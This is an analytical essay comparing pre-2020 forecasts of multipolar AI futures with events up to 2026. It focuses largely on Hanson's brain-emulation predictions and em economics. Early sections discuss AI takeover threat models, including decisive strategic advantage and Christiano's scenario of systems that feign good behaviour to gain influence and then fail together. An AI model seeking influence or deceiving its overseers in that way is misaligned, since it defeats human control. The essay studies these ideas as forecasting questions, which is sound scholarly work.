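# How pre-2020 scenarios of many competing AIs compare with what happened from 2020 to 2026

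## The scenarios being scored and the rule for scoring them

In writing about the future of AI, a multipolar scenario is one in which several actors with advanced AI coexist and none can dictate to the rest. The actors might be companies, states, or AI systems acting on their own account. Much of the discussion before 2020 focused instead on a scenario in which one project pulls so far ahead that it settles the future for everybody. A few writers doubted this, and between 2008 and early 2019 they described in some detail who would build and own the systems in a more crowded AI future, how fast a discovery in one laboratory would reach others, and whether a few general machines or many narrow ones would do the work. Such claims about how AI would be built, owned or spread are structural expectations, as distinct from dates and plot events. Many of them can be checked against the record up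 to December 2026.

### One winner or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word "singleton" for the opposite case, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. This definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that stays almost entirely out of sight and enforces a few background rules. A singleton can also contain a lot of variety, as a liberal state does. Counting companies is therefore a poor test of whether a singleton exists, because a thousand AI firms under an authority that nobody can challenge would still amount to one.

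*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives the usual account of how a single AI project could come to dominate. A team races to build the first AI that can improve itself. The AI improves fast enough to pull far ahead of rivals that were only slightly behind, the winner cripples them, and everything afterwards depends on the winning AI's goals. Bostrom calls the winning position a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

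How many actors share in a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, depends heavily on its speed. The frontier lag is the time a follower needs to match a score that the leading model reached earlier. If the lag is three months and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every week, the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable (both doubling times are invented). According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found gaps of a few months to a few years between leading and following projects in some historical cases. He also thought a second project could begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still end up hopelessly behind.

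Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissent for the same guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a technology is worth more when its owner can deploy it widely, and because a small group that keeps its invention to itself still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely. He added in the comments that even such a jump would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. Multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, and the world economy produced roughly $80 trillion in 2014.

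*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum of outcomes from one globally controlled system to a diverse network of people and AI agents, with arrangements such as a few governments with nationalised projects in between. A multipolar world may also be temporary. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms to nation states, which doesn't depend on an AI race. Because he gave no date, seven years of evidence can't refute his prediction.

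### The texts and what kind of claim each one makes

The oldest scenarios come from a long series of blog posts in late 2008, in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and a technical report by Yudkowsky from 2013. Yudkowsky expected a fast jump in one system, over weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to spread across a whole economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to the Industrial Revolution, in which each new technology became a starting point for the next.

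In his opening posts, Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool whose tools improve one another, and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. As a real case, he chose Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own computer tools to build better ones and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team displaced nobody, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to useful tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson and Yudkowsky were both making forecasts, though with very loose dates. Hanson also listed conditions that would change a leader's margin in any contest. The margin widens when winning once helps a competitor win again, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share technical standards. This list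 is analysis that a reader can accept without accepting Hanson's forecast. Yudkowsky accepted the list but focused mostly on the factors that widen the margin.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) consists mostly of conditional claims. In the chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom asks how large a lead would be, given the speed of takeoff and how easily ideas spread. In a later chapter, he considers what would happen to wages, capital and population growth if no singleton formed, and then asks whether one might form afterwards anyway.

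Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a multipolar economy in detail. An "em" is a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular scanned brain. One em could be trained to do a job and then copied a million times, creating a workforce that displaces humans in most jobs. Hanson told Scientific American, for *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he had taken one very specific scenario and applied standard theories to it. Fitch's interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, cites his odds of less than one in a thousand that the forecast would prove completely accurate. Hanson told Gizmodo that he was describing what is likely if nobody intervenes, before anyone decides what to try to change. The book is therefore a conditional forecast of what would follow if cheap ems arrived, and it remains untested if they don't. Hanson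 also forecast, much more loosely, that cheap ems would arrive "within perhaps a century".

Christiano wrote two of the texts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, because before anybody builds a powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. This forecast is unusually easy to check. "Slow" means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The word misleads people, because even a four-year doubling would be extremely fast by any historical standard. He conceded that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the pattern, and that the best case against him is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, since chimpanzees are like somewhat worse humans but are nearly useless at building a civilisation. He thought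 the analogy weak, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways for things to go wrong in a world that already depends on AI. In one, institutions get steadily better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, and people gradually lose their ability to steer society. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence, behave well as long as that helps them gain it, and then fail together during some crisis. Both stories assume that researchers fail at intent alignment, roughly the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. They also assume that AI is broadly deployed. Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would be closer to the stereotype of a single powerful machine. The fact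 that humans are still in control in 2026 does not, by itself, confirm or refute either story.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected to the stereotype on different grounds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he had circulated in pieces since December 2016, he argued that studies of advanced AI wrongly treated it as a mind with goals. He proposed instead the AI services model, in which general intelligence is a growing collection of task-focused services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. In this model, AI research speeds up as AI automates more of its tasks, without any system having to rewrite itself.

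Drexler was open about mixing prediction with advice. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), call the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In the report he defends the mixture, arguing that the services pattern describes how developers already work, that it is also safer, and that people adopt safety strategies more readily when these fit the direction the field is already taking. The mixture makes him the hardest of these writers to score. If developers departed from the pattern, that is evidence against his claim that they would find it natural and that self-directed agents would offer no compelling value, but not against his advice, which may have been good even if nobody followed it.

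### The technology that turned up

In February 2019, a month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large quantity of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It could translate, answer questions or write simple computer code after seeing a few examples in its input. This made it a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. OpenAI had eventually released GPT-2 with open weights, so others could run and alter the trained model on their own machines. For GPT-3 it sold API access instead, which is paid use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers. ChatGPT, a conversational version that OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, brought these systems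 a mass audience and prompted a rush of competing products. The leading models used more and more compute, the processing power needed to train and run them. Developers then used these models to build agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser. None of the six texts centres on a language model, which is the main difficulty in scoring them.

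### How to score a claim that nobody wrote as a bet

For each expectation, we ask what the writer said and on what condition, what the rival single-project view implied about the same matter, and which view's believers would have been more surprised by what happened.

People misremember what a scenario said more often than one might expect. Years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky recalled having argued that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and he took general-purpose models like GPT-3 as support for his side. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, who checked the debate book's predictions in 2023, searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but scoring has to rely on the written text over anyone's memory of it, including the author's.

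The question about the rival view keeps the multipolar writers from getting credit for outcomes that the single-winner view also allowed. That several companies were building advanced AI in 2026 is only weak evidence for the multipolar writers, because Bostrom's single-winner story also has rivals a few months behind the leader right up to the takeoff. Matters on which the two camps expected different things well before any takeover count for more, such as how much hardware a leading project would need. It also matters that the rival view's expectations come from what its defenders wrote at the time, because anyone retelling the single-winner story in 2026 already knows about language models.

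The test of surprise comes from 1a3orn's review of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. For each prediction, the review asked whether events would have surprised a person who believed Hanson much more than a person who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse, so each debater served as the baseline for the other. It used only one document, to avoid picking flattering or embarrassing quotations from two long careers. It covered only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived in the fifteen years or so since 2008, and favoured claims that the debaters had affirmed more than once. It also separated the clear calls from those that depended on a generous or hostile reading.

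1a3orn judged Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, but said that different weightings could support anything from rough parity to a clear win for Hanson, and warned that the sample was small. Yudkowsky did better on whether brain emulations would come before other AI and on the value of hand-built databases of knowledge, while Hanson did better on sharing between systems and on the importance of hardware.

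One reader of the review pointed out that astrologers are skilled at writing things that later readers will probably interpret as correct, and that this skill differs from forecasting. The objection applies to any exercise of this sort. If people still disagree about how a prediction turned out after the facts are in, it may never have been a prediction. The comments gave the objection some support, since 1a3orn considered sharing an easy win for Hanson while one commenter would have scored it for Yudkowsky. 1a3orn largely agreed about the general problem, having found it painful to extract clear predictions from 700 pages, and advised ignoring anyone who boasts of a track record without pointing to specific claims.

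Putting numbers on surprise shows how much damage vagueness does. Take an invented case. A believer in the multipolar view gives a probability of 0.7 to some outcome, say that at least three developers will have models of similar strength in a certain year. A believer in the single-project view gives it 0.3. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, sees the outcome happen and multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

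posterior odds = prior odds × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 7 to 3

Odds of 7 to 3 are a 70% probability for the multipolar view, which is a real shift but well short of confirmation. If the two believers had instead given the event probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, it would have moved the undecided person from 50% to just over 51%. A vague claim also justifies little change, because nobody can tell what probability its believer would have given the event, so the ratio of the two probabilities should be taken as close to one.

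A second outcome with the same ratio would raise the odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%, but only if the two outcomes are independent under each view. Structural outcomes seldom are. For example, if research leaks quickly between companies, followers catch up sooner and prices probably fall as well, so a scorer who counts these as three separate successes has mostly counted the leak three times. None of these writers attached probabilities to most of their claims, so in practice scorers can use the ratio to check their judgement but not to replace it.

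Each expectation receives one of four verdicts. It held if its condition came true and the outcome matched it in the terms the writer used. It failed if its condition came true, or it had none, and events contradicted it clearly enough that someone who believed it should have been surprised. A predicted date cannot be scored as failed until it has passed, so "within perhaps a century" cannot fail for a long time.

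The verdict "held in a changed form" is for an outcome that arrived in a different kind of system from the one the writer described. It is the easiest of the four verdicts to misuse, because the writer's argument must also apply to the new system, and a similar outcome alone doesn't show that. Hanson's reasoning about an army of copied workers, for instance, depends partly on trained minds being cheap to copy and partly on those minds being human, with human wants. Language models are also cheap to copy, so we can use them to test whatever he derived from copying alone. Whatever he derived from the minds being human falls, for now, under the last verdict, "not yet testable", along with every other claim whose premise has not come about and Bostrom's "eventually".

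## Whether brain emulations would come before other AI

The economy of copied workers in Hanson's *The Age of Em* depends on brain emulations arriving before any other AI that can do most human jobs. If another kind of AI arrives first, employers will have little reason to scan brains, and most of what the book describes will not happen. Hanson recognized this, and he argued that emulations would come first as well as assuming it.

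### What Hanson claimed

In *Setting the Stage*, part of the 2008 debate, Hanson (2008) described his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether emulation or other AI would come first as modest. Hanson thought emulation was more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky favoured "direct hand-coding", meaning AI that programmers design from a few big insights and many small ones. Hanson reasoned that trends put emulation about two to six decades away, but most older AI researchers thought success in their own field was many decades off, so "I guess emulation will come first". Counting from November 2008, his range for emulation is 2028 to 2068, which is still in the future as of December 2026.

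Hanson based his 2016 book *The Age of Em* on this guess. In the *Introduction*, he starts from the common view that the next great change in human life will come from robots smart enough to replace human workers wholesale, and guesses that the first such robots will be ems, "within roughly a century or so". According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% whether or not they held. If we ignore the "at least" and suppose that the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, including the assumption that ems come first.

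In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an answer written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, Hanson still thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, which pushes emulation back as well. If 2150 is the median for the first human-level AI of any kind, the median for emulation can't be earlier, and 2150 is more than a century after 2016.

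### Why emulation looked quicker

The argument compares two rates of progress. Hanson told Scientific American that emulation needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. All three still had to improve, but none required a breakthrough in understanding the mind.

Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. You could watch the program, guess how it works, and write new software that behaves the way you think the old program does. Or you could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one so that the program can run on it. The emulator works even if nobody understands the program. Hanson wanted to treat the brain the same way, so that engineers could have human-level intelligence on a computer without a theory of intelligence.

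For AI designed by hand, he relied on an informal survey. From 2012 he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), from a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, puts the answers in a table. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. With 5% as the typical answer, the extrapolation is one line:

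20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

A rate of 10% gives 200 years. Both are far longer than a century, so on these numbers emulation wins comfortably.

Slate Star Codex criticized the comparison as lopsided. Hanson acknowledged in the book that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, sooner than his own date for ems, but he relied on his own conversations rather than published surveys of hundreds of researchers. As far as the reviewer could tell, he hadn't asked any neuroscientists when emulation would arrive. The reviewer also expected AI research to speed up as funding increased. Hanson argued that progress usually grows much less than proportionately with funding, but the study he cited was about government spending on agricultural research. The blog Bayesian Investor was more sympathetic, but gave only about a 15% chance that he was basically right about the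 timing of other AI, even granting his assumptions about ems.

The survey answers gave reasons to doubt a straight-line extrapolation. They ranged from less than 0.5% to subfields that had already passed human level. Claire Cardie, who worked on language, answered 20% in 2013, and at that rate the whole distance would take one century instead of four. In four answers from 2014 to 2016, researchers in robotic grasping, data analysis, language and robotics said progress was accelerating, which a straight-line extrapolation ignores. One of them, the data analysis expert David Kelley, told Hanson in 2015 that he had seen acceleration only in the previous two or three years, according to Overcoming Bias' *AI Progress Estimate*. That was roughly when large neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images.

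### Where the argument went wrong

The researchers may well have been right about the methods they knew. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) describes two ways the extrapolation could mislead even if every answer was accurate. A few subfields might reach human level long before the rest, and people might count the result as general AI. Or an important subfield might not exist yet. For example, training one very large network on general text was barely a subfield when Hanson began asking.

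Emulation was attractive because it needed no theory of intelligence, and this method didn't need one either. Researchers choose a language model's general layout, and training determines the rest. Nobody writes down how to summarise an argument or repair a program, and nobody fully understands how the finished network does it. The method also needed no brain scans, because it could learn from the vast amount of writing people had already put online. Of the three technologies on Hanson's list, it needed only cheap computers, so progress that he had counted in favour of emulation helped this method at least as much.

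Slate Star Codex saw a hint in history that copying biology closely is usually harder than finding another way to get the same effect. Engineers built cars using the physics of engines rather than by imitating muscle. Birds inspired the Wright brothers, but their aeroplane did not flap its wings. Neural networks fit this pattern fairly well, since their designers took a loose idea from the brain and dropped nearly all the biological detail.

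Trained models already do skilled work that employers pay for, while no laboratory has emulated a worm. This should surprise anyone who expected emulations to come first, and the predicted order has so far been wrong. The question is not strictly settled, because the book's threshold is AI that replaces human workers wholesale, and no system does that yet.

How much this should count against Hanson depends on whether we score his modest 2008 preference for emulation or the 400-year extrapolation. Suppose the 2008 preference meant a 60% chance that emulation would come first, and Yudkowsky's view meant 40% (both numbers are invented). Other AI coming first would then move an undecided person only from 50% to 60% in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky doesn't get full credit for the method either, because Hanson listed hand-coding and emulation as the feasible approaches they agreed on, and training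 a huge network on text is neither. But anyone who took the 400-year extrapolation seriously would have given a very low probability to what happened between 2016 and 2026.

### How far emulation has come

Work on brain emulation continued in the meantime. In 2008, the year of the debate, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, then mostly a theoretical idea. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisited the subject and divided the work into recording what a living brain does, mapping how its neurons connect, and building a computer model that uses both kinds of data.

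Recording is the least developed of these. A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and modellers need to know when each cell fires and in response to what. Electrodes could follow a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now follow several thousand. Microscopes can film neurons engineered to glow when active, and can now cover nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective flow of data has grown about a hundredfold since the roadmap. But no one has yet recorded the individual spikes of even 90% of the neurons in the brain of any species.

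Recording neural activity is difficult even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the best recordings capture about half of a worm's neurons if it cannot move, and less than a third if it can. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body makes. In humans, the problem is mostly scale. Sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second, while the best optical recordings produce about 20 million (a million cells, 20 times a second). Electrodes also damage the tissue they pass through, and light doesn't reach far into a brain.

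Mapping has gone much better. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The first one, of *C. elegans*, came out in 1986 and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron.

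This is a 165-fold fall in about four decades, or a halving roughly every five years. For a human connectome to cost a billion dollars, the price would have to be about one cent per neuron. Falling from $100 to one cent would take about thirteen more halvings, so at the same pace a billion-dollar human map would arrive in the 2090s. That is too late for Hanson's 2008 range but fits the "century or so" of his book. The estimate is crude, and it is too optimistic in one respect, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of fish or flies. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the map of one fruit-fly neuron, and can need 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron.

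But software is now taking over the corrections. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to many times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. Another is protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a third is PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

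Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying the mouse figure by a thousand, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic and that microscopes and storage stay at today's prices. The first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and each later one would cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already exist.

Simulation is further along than either kind of data collection. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. But they had no wiring map of a human brain. They guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, though MRI is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. Worm emulation has been held back by a lack of measurements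 rather than computing power. Schons notes that one chip from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times more than a worm has.

The premise that the ingredients of emulation would keep improving has held up reasonably well, although Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. It is hard to know whether emulation would have come before other AI if it had attracted anything like the money that went into training neural networks.

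### The flies of 2026

The most advanced wiring maps, or connectomes, are of fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented MaleCNS, a connectome of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. It contains about 166,700 neurons. Unlike the first complete map of a fly's brain, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals to and from the body. Modellers can therefore connect a simulated brain to a simulated body through the same route the animal uses.

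Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies steering a robot and playing Doom, Minecraft, and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and explained why some viewers were wrong to conclude that somebody had uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on a single song, failed on others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, or used ordinary neural-network training to alter the connectome's own weights. In both cases the training could account for the skill, whatever the fly's wiring contributed.

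Mineault makes the more general point that a wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or what electrical properties each cell has. Modellers guess these values, take them from the literature, or fit them to data.

A brain model built partly on guesses can still reproduce some simple behavior. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues modeled a fly's brain by giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of each connection to its synapse count times one constant, which they tuned by trial and error. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced simple feeding and grooming responses. According to Schons, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test so that it wouldn't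 interfere with the feeding response, and the model couldn't fly, learn or sing.

Flies may also be an unusually easy test. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that the wiring produces much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. If so, the connection strengths that a wiring map omits probably matter more in a human brain, especially for copying a particular worker's skills.

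### Is a language model a partial emulation?

Hanson's claim that brain emulations would come before other AI could perhaps still be defended by counting GPT-3 as a rough emulation of people in general, though not of anyone in particular. Human writing comes from human brains, and a model that has learned from an enormous amount of it has picked up many human habits of thought.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may work differently inside. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't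 in the diary, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it had none. The diary doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same text.

A model trained on every email, recording and video from someone's life would need far less made-up detail to imitate them. It would still be a simulation under this definition, because nothing in the training makes its internal workings resemble the person's neurons. The difference might not matter to an employer for many jobs, but it matters a lot for the claim being scored here, since an em has to be built from a scan.

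Schons wrote in his essay that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. But in May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, that "in a sense" they are, because they replicate some aspects of human behaviour. The second answer fits his own report's definition of a simulation better. He did not call them emulations in either case.

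Hanson's software analogy supports the same conclusion. Training a language model is much closer to watching the old program and writing a new one that behaves like it, except that a training process produces the new program instead of a programmer guessing how to write it. Hanson contrasted this approach with emulation, so counting its success as a success for emulation would reverse his argument. He was right that engineers can obtain a mind-like thing without understanding it, but he applied the point to the wrong technology.

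Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will supply enough, and he doesn't expect them to preserve anyone's personality or memories. Such a model would count as an emulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, but it wouldn't be an em in Hanson's sense, and a firm couldn't use it to copy its best engineer.

### Whether AI could bring emulation forward

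AI is already speeding up part of the work. Software that traces neurons has done much to lower mapping costs, and PATHFINDER works because its developers trained a network on thousands of human-checked neurons until it could reject joins that looked biologically implausible. Better AI will probably also help with fitting models to recordings and with the old problem of working out what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry. Solving that problem may be essential, because Schons doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon.

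He still doubts that AI will shorten the whole project by much. Somebody has to preserve, cut, swell, stain and photograph tissue, and chemistry limits how fast several of these steps can go. The work has dozens of sequential stages, so making one a hundred times faster doesn't speed up the others. Much of the skill is hands-on knowledge that takes years to acquire, the equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to settle. If AI automates laboratories as well as software, some of these obstacles might matter less, particularly the shortage of trained workers. But the chemistry would still take time, and researchers would still need to test the method on smaller animals before destroying a human brain to scan it.

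Money could be a bigger obstacle than any of this. In Hanson's scenario, ems earn back their cost by doing jobs more cheaply than people. If trained models do the same jobs, anyone who spends $100 billion on a human scan must have another reason. Schons suggests several, including digital experiments for mental health research and a better understanding of how personality and consciousness relate to firing neurons. These are good reasons to do neuroscience, but they are unlikely to attract as much investment as a replacement for most human labour would.

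Schons estimates that a well-tested emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, is three to eight years away. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years in the human case. The late 2040s are near the middle of the range that Hanson gave in 2008, so Hanson may still be right about when emulations arrive. They would then come decades after the kind of AI that he expected them to precede.

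## What holds of the emulation economy when the copied workers are language models

Most of *The Age of Em* describes a world that doesn't exist, because other AI arrived before emulations. Researchers can still use language models to test the book's conclusions that depend only on cheap copying, but not those that depend on the copied workers having human minds.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, wrote in a list of objections to the book (Econlib, 2016) that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between ems and other general AI. He argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find.

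### Why copied labour should cost about as much as its hardware

Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour, and a trained em lawyer runs on computers that rent for $2 an hour (both numbers are invented). Anyone who makes one more copy and hires it out gains $98 an hour, so others do the same. Each new copy makes lawyers a little less scarce and lowers the rate, and copying stays profitable until the rate is close to $2. This process is very slow with human lawyers, because each one takes decades to raise and needs individual training.

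Hanson gave a fuller version in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* For each type of job, competition pushes the wage down to

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + entry payoff

The entry payoff is the extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. The training term shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If training an em lawyer costs $1 million and a million copies split the cost, each copy has to earn back one dollar over its career. *The Age of Em* puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. An em's subsistence cost is mostly computer rent, so Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that wages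 fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

The argument holds only if enough ems agree to be copied and do not organise to avoid competing with each other, as Hanson concedes in passages that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Factories must also be able to build hardware quickly, and governments must not prop up wages. Hanson thought minimum wages would be hard to enforce because employers could run hidden copies.

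Copying a language model doesn't require the worker's consent, because the developer decides how many copies to run. The competition is then between companies, and the entry payoff becomes the profit that persuades a second company to train a comparable model. If several comparable models are on sale, or if a good one has open weights that any cloud provider can run, the price should approach the hardware cost plus a share of the training cost. A single developer with no rivals could charge far more. Hanson's result therefore depends on competing sellers as well as cheap copying.

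The same reasoning implies that the wage premium for ability should vanish, because the most able em can be as plentiful as any other. Hanson expected an em economy to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, since lawyers would no longer be expensive. Language models fit this prediction very well. Developers who sell API access generally charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and a given model's rate is the same for a mathematical proof as for a shopping list. A hard task costs more only because the model reads or writes more text to complete it.

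Prices have also fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This 750-fold fall is unusually fast, since a rate of 13-fold a year would give only about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

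I am wary of counting these falls as direct confirmation of Hanson's claim, which concerns the gap between price and hardware cost. Chips don't get 13 times cheaper every year, and profit margins can't keep shrinking at that rate, so most of the fall must come from engineers getting the same score with less computation. Hanson thought engineers could do very little of this for ems, because people understand brains too poorly to reorganise them, so em wages could fall only about as fast as computing prices. Engineers can redesign a language model from scratch every few months, and the price of its work has fallen faster than his argument suggests.

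### The price of AI work and the wages of people

None of this tells us what happens to a human lawyer. Hanson had worked on this question long before the book. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents determine how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machines good enough to replace them, U. A competitive employer pays a worker what one more worker adds to output, which here is αY/L.

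While machine workers are too expensive, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person. Once building machine workers is profitable, investors keep building them until they earn the same return as other computers. People and machines then compete for the same work, and the wage for both falls with the price of computers.

In a later version of Hanson's model, computers take over many types of job one by one. The jobs complement each other, so cheaper and better work by computers in some of them makes human work in the others more valuable. Human wages therefore rise at first, and may fall only once computers do most jobs. People who accept the model and people who reject it would both expect healthy employment in the early phase, so the employment figures of 2026 are weak evidence for or against it.

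Prime-age employment in 2026 is near its all-time high, according to *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a summary of podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford sees no sign of economy-wide job destruction either, but adds that AI will probably affect entry-level jobs.

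Particular offices may differ. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 people did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He calls this a thought experiment and admits that many friends and former colleagues disliked it. If he is right, AI could substitute for about 25 of the staff and make the other ten more productive, so both effects in Hanson's model would appear in the same office.

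In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives a modern version of the long-run argument. He supposes that AI can do all useful work given enough compute. A person's wage is then at most the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Say that replacing an accountant for an hour takes 50 units of compute, and each unit would produce $1 of output elsewhere (invented numbers again). An employer won't pay the accountant more than $50 for that hour, because compute would be cheaper. If AI is already doing some of that work, the wage won't fall much below $50 either, because hiring the accountant frees compute worth that much.

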